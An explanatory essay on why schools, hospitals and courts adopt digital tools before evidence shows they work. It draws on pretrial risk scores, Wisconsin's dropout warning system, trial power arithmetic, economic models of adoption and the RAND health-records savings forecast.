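# Why large technology deployments run ahead of the evidence that they work

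## What it means for deployment to run ahead of evidence

In January 2020, the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, began receiving a computed risk score for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Four years later, Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported the results of the county's own trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). The score had changed some bail decisions, but there was no detectable change in new crime, missed court dates or days in jail.

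Dane County was unusual mainly because it ran a trial at all. Schools, hospitals and courts have repeatedly adopted digital tools on a large scale years before anyone measured whether the tools improved learning, health or justice. Why does deployment so often come first? When researchers do measure the effect, do their results ever arrive in time to affect decisions about the tools?

### Who buys the tools and who bears the harm

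Schools use tutoring software and scores that predict which pupils will drop out. Hospitals use electronic records, automatic alerts and programs that help with diagnosis. In pretrial courts, a judge or other judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. A risk assessment tool is a scoring rule that turns a defendant's record into an estimated chance of rearrest or of missing court. Dane County uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which draws on nine factors. Officials who see the score need not follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

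| Field | Who buys | Who pays | Who uses the tool | Who bears the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | School and district leaders, state education departments | Taxpayers, through education budgets | Teachers, counsellors, pupils | Pupils, who lose teaching time |
| Hospitals | Managers of hospitals and health systems | Patients, insurers and taxpayers | Doctors and nurses | Patients |
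| Pretrial courts | Counties and states | Taxpayers, sometimes with help from foundations | Judges and other judicial officers | Defendants in jail without a conviction; victims of crimes by people whom the court released |

The people hurt by a bad tool are almost never the ones who bought it. Liu and colleagues write that a doctor or teacher can act on a prediction or ignore it, while the patient or pupil can only respond, appeal or contest. Many institutions also lack the data or staff to build their own tool, so they buy one from a vendor whose performance figures come from a different population.

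Since 1962, US federal law has required companies to test a drug rigorously before selling it. In *How do we know if education technology even works?*, Neuhaus, Thomas Kane and Philip Oreopoulos argue that classroom software should also be tested before wide adoption, because some pupils who spend their time on a program that fails may get no second chance.

### Accuracy evidence and impact evidence

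Vendors usually have accuracy evidence, which is evidence that a tool's predictions or answers are correct. They get it by comparing the predictions with what later happened, or the answers with an answer key. Impact evidence is evidence that using the tool changes the outcome people care about, compared with what would have happened without it. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which the UK government updated in July 2025, makes the same distinction and excludes technical benchmarks from its definition of impact evaluation.

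In 2012 Wisconsin launched a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked it against nearly a decade of records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk, so the score ranks pupils well.

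To find out whether the ranking helped anyone, researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk category. These pupils are nearly alike, except that the state flagged one group for priority help. The flag raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%). The score may therefore have changed nothing, even though it sorts pupils correctly. Lack of use doesn't obviously explain this, because about two-thirds of schools log on regularly, and the result was just as uncertain among schools that actively used the system.

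Predicting a pupil's performance helps the pupil only if it leads to action, such as tutoring or financial support, which is a central point of *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023). Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools had too little guidance and money to act on the predictions. They also doubt that finding the pupils at risk was the main difficulty. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and those schools could be identified without individual risk scores.

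A prediction model can even stay accurate while harming patients. Suppose a model predicts that a certain group of patients will do badly, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped them. The patients do badly, so the model looks as accurate after deployment as it did before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes a set of models that behave this way. It also shows that a model that meets the usual standard of being well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% go on to have the event. If that is true before doctors see the scores and remains true after they act on them, their actions have not changed how often the event happens at any level of the score.

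Tools that answer questions have the same problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever source they would normally use at home. The three language models, tested on their own, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the comparison group. Some left out symptoms, and others didn't choose a correct condition that the model had suggested. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old and the patients were fictional, so the figures are a poor guide to how current chatbots affect people's health. They do show that a model can score almost perfectly on its own without helping the people who use it.

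### Ways of measuring impact

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns a tool at random to some people or sites and compares them with the rest. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from either the tool or luck, and statisticians can estimate how much of it luck could plausibly explain. If diagnoses improve when doctors work with an AI system, the result supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow in the trial, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) stresses. It doesn't show whether the model could safely work alone. In AI trials, people in the comparison group may also use a chatbot anyway, or the vendor may update the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both among the threats to a valid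 result and recommends using the same model version throughout the study.

In a staged rollout, an institution deploys a tool to sites or users in successive groups. This works as an evaluation only if those still waiting serve as a comparison, and it works best if the order is random. Staged access can look similar, but the developer releases a product to selected users first, for safety or commercial reasons, without planning a comparison group. The developer may learn a lot about faults and misuse, but it cannot learn whether the product made those users better off.

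A natural experiment replaces random assignment with a law, date or threshold that was not set for research. The Wisconsin cutoff is an example. It shows a common limit of the method, because the estimate covers only the effect of the high-risk flag on pupils near the cutoff and not what the system did for everyone else.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting data on a tool's performance and harms while it is in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Monitoring can reveal failures that no test before release would have triggered. But without a comparison group, it can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

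### When an evaluation has caught up

The evidence lag is the time between a tool's mass deployment and the first credible estimate of its impact. It was four years for the Dane County score and about eleven for Wisconsin's dropout score.

An evaluation has caught up with a deployment if it gives a credible estimate of the impact of a version still in use, in time to inform a decision. This matters more than the length of the lag, because an evaluation can catch up after a long lag or fail to after a short one.

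A credible estimate of a tool's effect needs a comparison group that approximates what would have happened without the tool, and enough people to distinguish a worthwhile effect from none. The Wisconsin study has a sound comparison, but its interval runs from slight harm to a large benefit, so it gives a state official little help in deciding whether to keep paying for the tool.

The condition about versions matters most for AI. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, use the term "intervention drift" for changes in a product's model, interface or content while researchers are still studying it. They do not treat every update as a new product, because a tutoring program's underlying model may change while its way of giving feedback stays the same. Researchers can reasonably apply an old estimate to a new version if there is good reason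 to think the changed parts did not produce the effect. Otherwise, the estimate is for a product that schools no longer have.

In medicine this has become normal. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. Unlike the evidence lag, this interval starts at release and covers studies of every kind. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. The median randomized trial tested a 21-month-old model, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Half of them did not specify which version they had used, so nobody can check whether it is still in service.

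Most of the difference in lag came from researchers choosing older models to test, rather than from the length of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, randomized trials lagged no further behind than other designs. That comparison included only 22 trials, so trial length may still play some part.

Whether evidence comes too late depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Dane County's trial finished too late to inform the decision to put the score into every case, but not too late to inform a later decision to keep or drop it. An evaluation can also arrive in time and have no influence, which is a different problem.

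### Why trials are large and slow

Much of the delay comes from arithmetic. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered statisticians a rule short enough to memorize:

n per arm = 16 × variance / effect²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the effect is the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect. The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures the spread of scores. Researchers also use the SD as a unit for comparing effect sizes across tests.

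Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* shows where the 16 comes from. If researchers could repeat a trial many times, its results would scatter around the true effect. The typical size of that scatter, the standard error, is SD × √(2/n). By convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty if the tool did nothing. For the trial to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The effect must therefore equal 2.8 × SD × √(2/n), and solving for n gives 15.7 × variance / effect², or roughly 16. This figure assumes a 0.05 significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases it to 21. Keeping the 80% chance but using the stricter 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines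 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims would increase it to about 27.

If a tutoring program raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs 16 / 0.2² = 400 pupils per arm to detect the effect, since the variance is 1 when scores are measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils, or 1,600 per arm.

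Four hundred is manageable, and such a trial can be quick. Harrison and colleagues took four weeks to test an AI science tutor called Medly against ordinary revision in English schools, with 644 pupils completing the final test. By Lehr's rule, a trial of this size can detect an effect of about 0.22 SD. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool whether or not pupils used it, was 0.33 SD. But 31% of the pupils who sat the first test never sat the last one, more pupils dropped out of the comparison group, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

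That calculation assumes that the trial randomizes each pupil separately. Often it has to randomize whole classes, because a teacher cannot easily run two versions of a lesson in one room. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and other influences, so their scores tend to be similar and each extra pupil adds less information. With classes of 25 and a within-class correlation of 0.15, a class provides about as much information as five or six unrelated pupils, and the required number of pupils grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. The 400 pupils per arm become about 1,840, or 74 classes per arm.

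Recruiting 148 classes takes time, and researchers must then wait for the outcome. A Wisconsin pupil who receives a dropout score at the start of grade 5 will not graduate for almost eight years. Researchers often settle for test scores, partly because they are available sooner.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect. Suppose one person in 10,000 normally suffers a serious injury, and a tool doubles that risk. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the average rate times one minus that rate, here about 0.00015, and the effect is 0.0001. The rule then gives 16 × 0.00015 / 0.00000001 = 240,000 people per arm. Even a trial of that size would compare only about 24 injuries in one group with about 48 in the other.

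A small trial with no injuries is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Another rule of thumb from Columbia University is that if nothing goes wrong among n people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 400 pupils that is 0.75%, or 75 times the background rate in this example. Few institutions could enrol 480,000 people in a trial before adopting a tool, so evidence about harms this rare will usually have to come from monitoring or natural experiments once the tool is in mass use.

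## Theories of why deployment comes first

Good evidence takes time because studies need large enough samples, but that doesn't explain why schools, hospitals and courts deploy technology without it. Drug companies need large enough samples too, and they still have to finish their trials before they can sell. Most theories of the difference hold that somebody who could have paid for an evaluation had an incentive not to. Timing could also delay evidence even if everyone wanted it, and some economists argue that deploying first is sometimes the right choice.

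### Sponsors who could lose by finding out

In *It pays to be ignorant*, Pritchett (2002) tried to explain why governments so rarely commission rigorous evaluations of their own programs. A program's advocates need a budget for it, and a credible estimate of its impact may reduce their political support, so they invest too little in producing one.

A summary on the blog Pie and Policy describes three groups that a program's advocate must persuade. Core supporters need little convincing, because they are altruistic or have a stake in the program, such as a delivery contract. A middle group resembles the general public, who would be giving up some of their own money. Hard-headed economists expect large effects and accept only randomized trials as proof. The advocate can spend money on a rigorous trial, or run a pilot and spend the money promoting it.

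The following figures are illustrative and not Pritchett's. Suppose a program gets a budget of 100 if the undecided middle group believes in it, and 20 if only core supporters do. The sponsor thinks it has a 0.6 probability of working, and a free trial would settle the question in public. If the undecided already believe, running the trial gives an expected budget of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

compared with a certain 100 for not running it. Now take a sponsor who sees only a 0.3 probability of success, and whose undecided group is unconvinced. The trial gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, compared with 20 without it. The sponsor with weak support evaluates, and the one with strong support does not.

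The sponsor's confidence matters little. If the sponsor thinks the program works with probability p, the expected budget with a trial is 20 + 80p, which is still only 96 when the sponsor is 95% sure. Once the undecided believe the program works, a trial can only lose the sponsor money. The theory therefore holds even if nobody lies or suspects that the program fails. A law against selling without a trial changes the comparison by cutting the budget without a trial to zero, which is roughly the situation drug companies face.

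Very effective programs are an exception, because a good result also persuades the economists. If their support is worth another 15, the trial yields 20 + 95p, and a sponsor who is more than about 84% sure of a good result should run it. Pie and Policy gives vaccination and PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program, as examples of programs effective enough to be worth testing.

The doubtful assumption in Pritchett's theory is that undecided people draw no conclusion from a missing trial. A school district might reason that a vendor with a good product would have tested it. The vendor would then have to run a trial to make the sale. But this reasoning only works if good products usually come with trials, and a buyer who has hardly ever seen a trial can't infer much from the lack of one. The advocates in Pritchett's theory also have an interest in keeping bad results quiet, including their rivals'.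 They develop a code of silence because anyone who leaks a competitor's failed trial can expect the same treatment later.

### One buyer pays and every buyer learns

Buyers could pay for trials themselves, but each waits for another to pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trial of a reading program costs $1 million, and that knowing the result would save each of 500 school districts $20,000. Together the districts would save $10 million, but a district that paid for the trial alone would spend $1 million to save $20,000. Evidence of this kind is a public good, because one district can use it without leaving any less for the others, and the district that paid can't easily charge them.

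An essay in Boston Review makes the same argument about aid agencies and education ministries. An agency deciding whether to evaluate a program may ignore what everyone else would learn from the evaluation, and so conclude that it isn't worth doing.

This explains why trials are scarce, but not why anyone buys without one, since a district could wait for somebody else's trial. The essay suggests that a district might not wait because institutions reward their staff for getting programs running. At the World Bank and similar agencies, performance was for a long time measured mainly by the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent, so an official who spent the year waiting for evidence had nothing to report.

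A vendor is better able to pay for research, because it sells to all 500 districts and would profit from a good result in each. But the vendor is also the sponsor in Pritchett's model, and a bad result would hurt its sales in all 500. Companies that do pay for research may also prefer to study the equipment. *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies* (1997), a British review, found that telecommunications companies had funded many of the evaluations of telemedicine, which lets doctors examine patients or scans over a communications link. Those studies were biased towards the technological side of the systems.

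Free-riding explains less of the shortage if results transfer poorly between districts. If results from a trial in Boston mostly don't apply in Phoenix, Phoenix has less to gain from waiting for them and more reason to run its own trial. But many districts would still be too small for a trial that randomizes whole classes.

### Officials who have promised success

The psychologist Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, attributed the problem to the position of the people who run the program. Politicians and officials usually promote a reform as though it were certain to succeed, so evidence that it failed would discredit them. Campbell called them trapped administrators, for whom there is "safety under the cloak of ignorance". Vague results and the lack of a proper comparison group give administrators more control over what gets said about the program.

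Administrators can also collect data in ways that favour their programme, and Campbell gives them mock advice on how to do it. One method is to collect testimonials from participants, who tend to be grateful and polite, especially if they sign their names and hand the form to the person who helped them. Another is to compare people who completed a training course with people who signed up and never came. Those who finish are likely to be more determined and to have more stable families, so they would do better later even if the course were worthless. A software company does the same when it compares pupils who completed the recommended lessons with pupils who rarely logged in.

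Officials can also mislead themselves. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284, and Ribicoff announced that the program had saved 40 lives. But governments tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be more ordinary whatever they do. Campbell thought the crackdown had done some good, but that at least part of the drop would have happened without it. A school that buys software after a bad set of test scores can make the same mistake.

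Campbell's main remedy was for officials to stake their reputations on the importance of a problem instead of on one solution. They would propose to try policy A for five years and move to policy B if nothing improved, so a failed trial would be an expected part of their work. Campbell also proposed "staged innovation", an early form of the randomized staged rollout. A government can rarely introduce a reform everywhere at once, so drawing lots for the order adds little or no delay. An institution that phases in a tool in whatever order is convenient misses the chance to evaluate it with few extra resources.

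In Pritchett's explanation, advocates avoid evidence in order to win a budget. Campbell places the problem later, when administrators are bound by promises that they or their party made to win the budget. Replacing the administrator might therefore solve the problem Campbell describes, but it would not solve Pritchett's.

### Too early, then too late

An honest sponsor with plenty of money might still find no good time to run a trial. David Collingridge described a general version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control in its early stages, but too little is known then about its social harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

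*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on cars. People come to depend on them too, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how constituencies grow up around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it.

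Martin Buxton met the same problem when evaluating heart transplants. In the early 1980s the UK health department commissioned him to lead a study of their costs and benefits. According to Drummond and Banta (2009), in *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom*, one practical issue was how to evaluate a technology that keeps changing. Health economists now quote "Buxton's law" in several wordings. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, trace it to a chapter Buxton published in 1987 and give it as "always too early for rigorous evaluation until, unfortunately, it is suddenly too late".

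*Beyond Buxton* (Blencowe and Blazeby, 2016) points out that the problem is especially common in surgery, where new techniques spread quickly and usually without evaluation. The 1997 British review shows how the opportunity for a trial can disappear. Surgeons need to practice a new operation before a trial, or the trial will measure their inexperience. They also need to be unsure which operation is better, because a surgeon who prefers one may feel obliged to give it to every patient. Practice tends to remove that uncertainty, so by the time surgeons are skilled enough for a fair test, they may no longer be willing to randomize patients.

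Enthusiasm for a new technology can make it harder to test, as happened with keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. Pioneers reported good results, the media publicized them, and patients began asking for the operation. Researchers abandoned one proposed trial partly because surgeons felt they could no longer ethically offer the old method. Patients can also make trials harder to run. In a US trial of chorionic villus sampling, a prenatal test, some people refused to take part because they feared getting the standard procedure instead.

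One solution is to randomize from the first patient. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* recounts the researcher Chalmers's ethical argument that, while nobody knows which operation is better, random assignment gives each patient a fair chance of getting the better one. The British review also recommends randomizing from the start, then repeating the assessment as the technology changes. The first results would be a poor guide to what experienced surgeons could achieve, but later trials could build on them.

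Buxton's law, which says it is always too early to evaluate a technology until suddenly it is too late, does not always hold. A British review compared several fast-changing technologies and found that regulators had confined gene therapy to research, or restricted its spread, until assessments were satisfactory, while telemedicine faced no such controls. How authorities assessed a technology depended more on how risky it seemed than on how fast it changed. Evaluation comes too late mainly where nobody has the power to delay a technology's use until it has been assessed.

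Croy objects instead that few technologies are completely new. Someone in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of petrol ones. By the same reasoning, a district buying its third tutoring program can learn something from the first two.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and that people should instead prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered and reversed quickly and cheaply. Croy replies that nobody knows at the start how much this flexibility will cost or how much of it they will need. That is a fair criticism of the advice as a general rule, but some things that affect the cost are fairly predictable for a school or hospital buying software, such as the length of the contract and the price of retraining staff.

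### The case for deploying first

Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains that assessing a new medical technology requires a sufficient number of patients, which may mean using it widely before anyone has firm data on its benefits. Waiting may also keep a good treatment from people who need it. Economists have modeled how fast to adopt a technology that might be harmful, and two of their models lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn.

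In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one, such as generative AI. There is some probability that the new technology will turn out to be badly harmful, which the model calls a disaster. A sector that has already switched may then be unable to switch back. Society should move a sector to the new technology when

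gain from using it now > µ × λ × η × L

Here µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. The longer society goes without a disaster, the lower µ becomes and the more sectors pass the test. Adoption should therefore be slow at first and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and there would be no reason to delay.

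Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and show that faster improvement can therefore call for slower adoption. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of that damage. In one of their examples of irreversibility, language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools once they are in use, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

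In one model, people learn about a technology's danger as time passes, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Under that assumption, people learn nothing about the harms by delaying adoption.

Gans's model has two periods. The technology brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability µ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1. If the planner deploys everywhere in the first period, the truth comes out, and a harmful technology can be withdrawn. The expected payoff is

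b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

Deploying is worthwhile as long as this payoff is positive, which requires µ to be below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff equation requires a plus.) With b = 10, d = 20 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 66%, compared with 50% if the planner could learn nothing from deployment. So a planner who thinks the technology is probably harmful may still want to deploy it to find out. If withdrawal is impossible, deploying everywhere is best only when the chance of harm is below 34%, although partial deployment can still be worthwhile above that.

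Which assumption about learning is more realistic depends on the kind of harm. Gans assumes that if a harmful technology reaches 5% of its potential users, there is a 5% chance of noticing the harm. That is reasonable for rare injuries, which may take hundreds of thousands of users to detect. It is much too pessimistic for average effects on health or on how much pupils learn. A few hundred pupils in each arm of a trial can be enough to detect such effects, and giving the program to another million would add little.

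In both models, the absence of bad news also counts as good news, which makes sense only if somebody is looking for bad news. Wisconsin went eleven years without bad news about its dropout score, but that was no evidence that the score was helping pupils.

### How much depends on withdrawal

Buyers can deploy a technology and gather information about it while it is in use, but older models of technology adoption leave out this option. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes one by McCardle, in which a buyer adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one. Between the thresholds, the buyer pays for more information and postpones the decision.

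An invented example shows when deploying a tool during its evaluation is better than waiting for the results. The tool has a 0.6 probability of producing a gain of 10 a year and otherwise causes a loss of 10 a year. It lasts six years, and an evaluation takes two years to show whether it works. On average the tool gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 a year, so an institution that deploys it and never evaluates it can expect 12. An institution that waits for the evaluation gets nothing for two years and then has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 a year for four years, so it can expect 24. If it instead deploys the tool during the evaluation and withdraws it on failure, it can expect an extra 2 a year for the first two years, for a total of 28.

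| Strategy | Expected gain if a failed tool can be withdrawn | Expected gain if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy and never evaluate | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for a trial, then deploy only if the tool works | 24 | 24 |
| Deploy everywhere while evaluating | 28 | 12 |
| Deploy at half the sites and compare them with the rest, then decide | 26 | 18 |

If withdrawal is impossible, evaluating during deployment is worth no more than not evaluating, because the institution can't act on the result. If w is the probability that the institution would withdraw a failed tool, deploying everywhere while evaluating yields 12 + 16w, which exceeds the 24 from waiting only if w is more than 0.75. The advantage over waiting also disappears if withdrawing the tool loses 10, the equivalent of one good year's gain.

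Deploying everywhere also leaves no untreated sites for comparison, so the evaluation needs a natural experiment, which may not exist. Starting with half the sites, as in Campbell's staged innovation, gives up only 2 of the 28 and keeps the comparison.

The example also assumes that the tool is more likely to help than to harm. If the probability of success were 0.4, the institution's expected loss over the first two years would be 4, and waiting would be better even with perfect withdrawal.

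England's health service has tried a version of deploying technology while evaluating it. In 2022 NICE, the body that advises it on which treatments and devices to use, introduced early value assessments, through which it can recommend a promising digital tool or device for use on condition that the company collects more evidence, usually over three years. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out some of these assessments, report that by May 2025 NICE had published 21 of them and recommended 19 for this kind of evidence collection, which none had yet completed.

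They worry that the plans rely mostly on data from routine use, that there are no agreed standards for the quality of the data, and that companies face no clear penalty for collecting it badly. The health service is unlikely to recover what it spent on training and on connecting the software to its systems, and removing a product may cost even more. Under the traditional approach, the company carries the financial risk while it gathers evidence. Early deployment moves that risk to patients, whose other care may suffer if the money goes to something that doesn't work. NICE has the formal power to withdraw a recommendation, so w isn't zero, but nobody yet knows whether it is above 0.75.

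### What would count against each theory

| Theory | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors fear losing support (Pritchett) | Popular tools get few rigorous trials, and sponsors who lack support seek them out | Vendors of popular tools volunteer for independent trials; bad results don't reduce budgets |
| Evidence is a public good | Governments, foundations and very large buyers pay for most trials | Small buyers often pay for their own; large buyers evaluate no more than small ones |
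| Officials are tied to success (Campbell) | Officials accept only weak comparisons for tools they launched, and their successors are more willing to test | Officials randomize tools that they championed |
| There is no good time (Collingridge, Buxton) | Even willing, well-funded evaluators finish too late, especially for fast-changing tools | Trials finish in time wherever someone requires them; institutions drop entrenched tools after bad results |
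| Early use reveals harm (Gans) | Mass use brings problems to light, and institutions then act on them | Tools stay in mass use for years with no estimate of their impact, or after evidence of failure |

A rule that requires trials before sale helps distinguish these explanations. It should produce evidence in time if incentives are the main obstacle, but too late if the main obstacle is timing. The history of drugs and gene therapy supports the incentive explanation, though it may not apply to software, which often changes during a trial while a drug's formula stays the same.

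The evidence from Dane County for Campbell's theory is mixed. Officials who feared what a trial would show would probably not have let researchers randomize the risk score. But the county then extended its use of the score without waiting for the results, which suggests that the decision didn't depend on them.

The public-good theory is harder to apply to the US government's subsidy for electronic health records, because a payer that large could have kept much of the benefit of a trial. Pritchett's model assumes that bad results threaten a program's funding, which researchers can check by following what city governments and other sponsors did after their own trials. If programs with bad results usually keep their money, sponsors have little to fear from an evaluation, and the shortage of trials must have some other cause.

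## How the deployment decisions were made in schools, hospitals and courts

In February 2009, the US Congress committed up to $27 billion to get hospitals and doctors to use electronic medical records. Nine months earlier, its own budget analysts had warned that the best-known forecasts significantly overstated the savings. Nobody had measured what a national program would do, but Congress had a careful review of the existing evidence, so a shortage of evidence can't fully explain its decision.

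### The forecast of $81 billion a year

The money came through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. Much of the optimism behind it came from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. Its paper *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. No more than a quarter of hospitals had adopted them at the time, so the researchers had to predict a national effect from the experience of early users.

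They collected published reports of savings, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, and used the spread of the results to set a range for each kind of saving. Where they found only a few useful articles, they assumed a similar spread. They then scaled the savings to other hospitals and practices, based on the characteristics of the organizations that had reported them. Finally, they simulated fifteen years of adoption, assuming that every new user would get at least part of the reported benefit. They generally reported the average of the simulations.

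With 90% of providers using the systems, efficiency savings came to about $77 billion a year. Shorter hospital stays accounted for $35 billion of that, savings in nurses' time for $14 billion, and lower spending on drugs outside hospital for $11 billion. Preventing harmful drug reactions added about $4.5 billion.

The largest item in RAND's estimate, savings from shorter hospital stays, had thin support, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008). It rested on three studies. Two covered a single hospital each and reported reductions as different as 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were cutting costs for other reasons. RAND also assumed that a hospital's costs would fall in proportion to the length of stay. But if a patient has a scan on the second day instead of the third and goes home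 a day early, the hospital still pays for the scan.

Hillestad and colleagues made another choice that raised the estimate. When a study found that electronic records had no effect or a negative one, they treated the result as a probable sign of poor implementation. In an invented example, four hospitals save 10% with a new system and six save nothing, so the average saving is 4%. A researcher who excludes the six gets 10%, and applying that figure to the whole country makes the estimate of national savings two and a half times too large.

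A note at the end of the paper deals with one such result. A study published that year had found that computerized drug ordering increased medication errors because of faults in the software and its interface. Hillestad and colleagues assumed this would not happen with a modern system and a carefully redesigned process.

A government that subsidizes record systems pays for the bad implementations along with the good ones, so it needs to know the average effect. RAND left out the bad implementations, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a technology can do at its best, and it described its figures that way. It called the savings "potential" because they depended on hospitals adopting connected systems widely and using them effectively, and on changes in health care itself. RAND also acknowledged that the evidence was "not robust enough to make strong predictions".

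The paper nevertheless ends by urging the government to act immediately. RAND's short summary for policymakers, *Health Information Technology* (2005), repeats that advice and keeps the condition that hospitals implement the systems properly. It leaves out the admission that the evidence is weak and the decision to discount disappointing studies.

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the research. Cerner and General Electric sold record systems to hospitals, so they had an interest in a high estimate, though this doesn't show that they influenced the result. Cerner's annual revenue was $1 billion in 2005 and was expected to reach $3 billion by 2013.

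### What Congress knew in 2009

The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress. In a 2008 review, it concluded that RAND's forecast was not an appropriate guide to the effects of legislation, and that adopting the technology was generally not enough by itself to save much money. One reason was the way insurers pay doctors. Electronic records can show that a patient has already had a test, but a doctor who earns money from each test loses income by not repeating it. RAND had assumed that such obstacles would go away. It had also compared future adoption with the level in 2004, so its forecast included savings from hospitals that would have bought the technology without any new law.

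RAND replied that its estimate was conservative because it left out several other possible benefits. The budget office stood by its criticism in a blog post, *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008). It was concerned about the analysis and about how people were using the $80 billion figure in the policy debate, but had no complaint about the study's funding or peer review.

A second forecast, from the Center for Information Technology Leadership, had put the savings at a similar figure, $77.8 billion a year. The center was a nonprofit research group with technology companies among its sponsors. Barack Obama's presidential campaign used its number, according to The Washington Post's *The machinery behind health-care reform* (2009). The center worked closely with HIMSS, a trade group with about 350 corporate members, and a doctor named Blackford Middleton came to lead both boards. Middleton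 said the sponsors had no influence on the research. The budget office had criticized this forecast too, partly because it compared a fully connected system with one that had almost no information technology.

In December 2008, HIMSS asked the incoming Obama administration for at least $25 billion for health information technology, which it called a "proven tool" in *Enabling Healthcare Reform Using Information Technology* (2008). Earlier bills to promote electronic records had stalled in Congress. This time the proposal went into an emergency economic stimulus bill, although hospitals would receive no payments until 2011. The president of HIMSS told the Washington Post that Obama had found a way to move forward "without the crippling policy debate".

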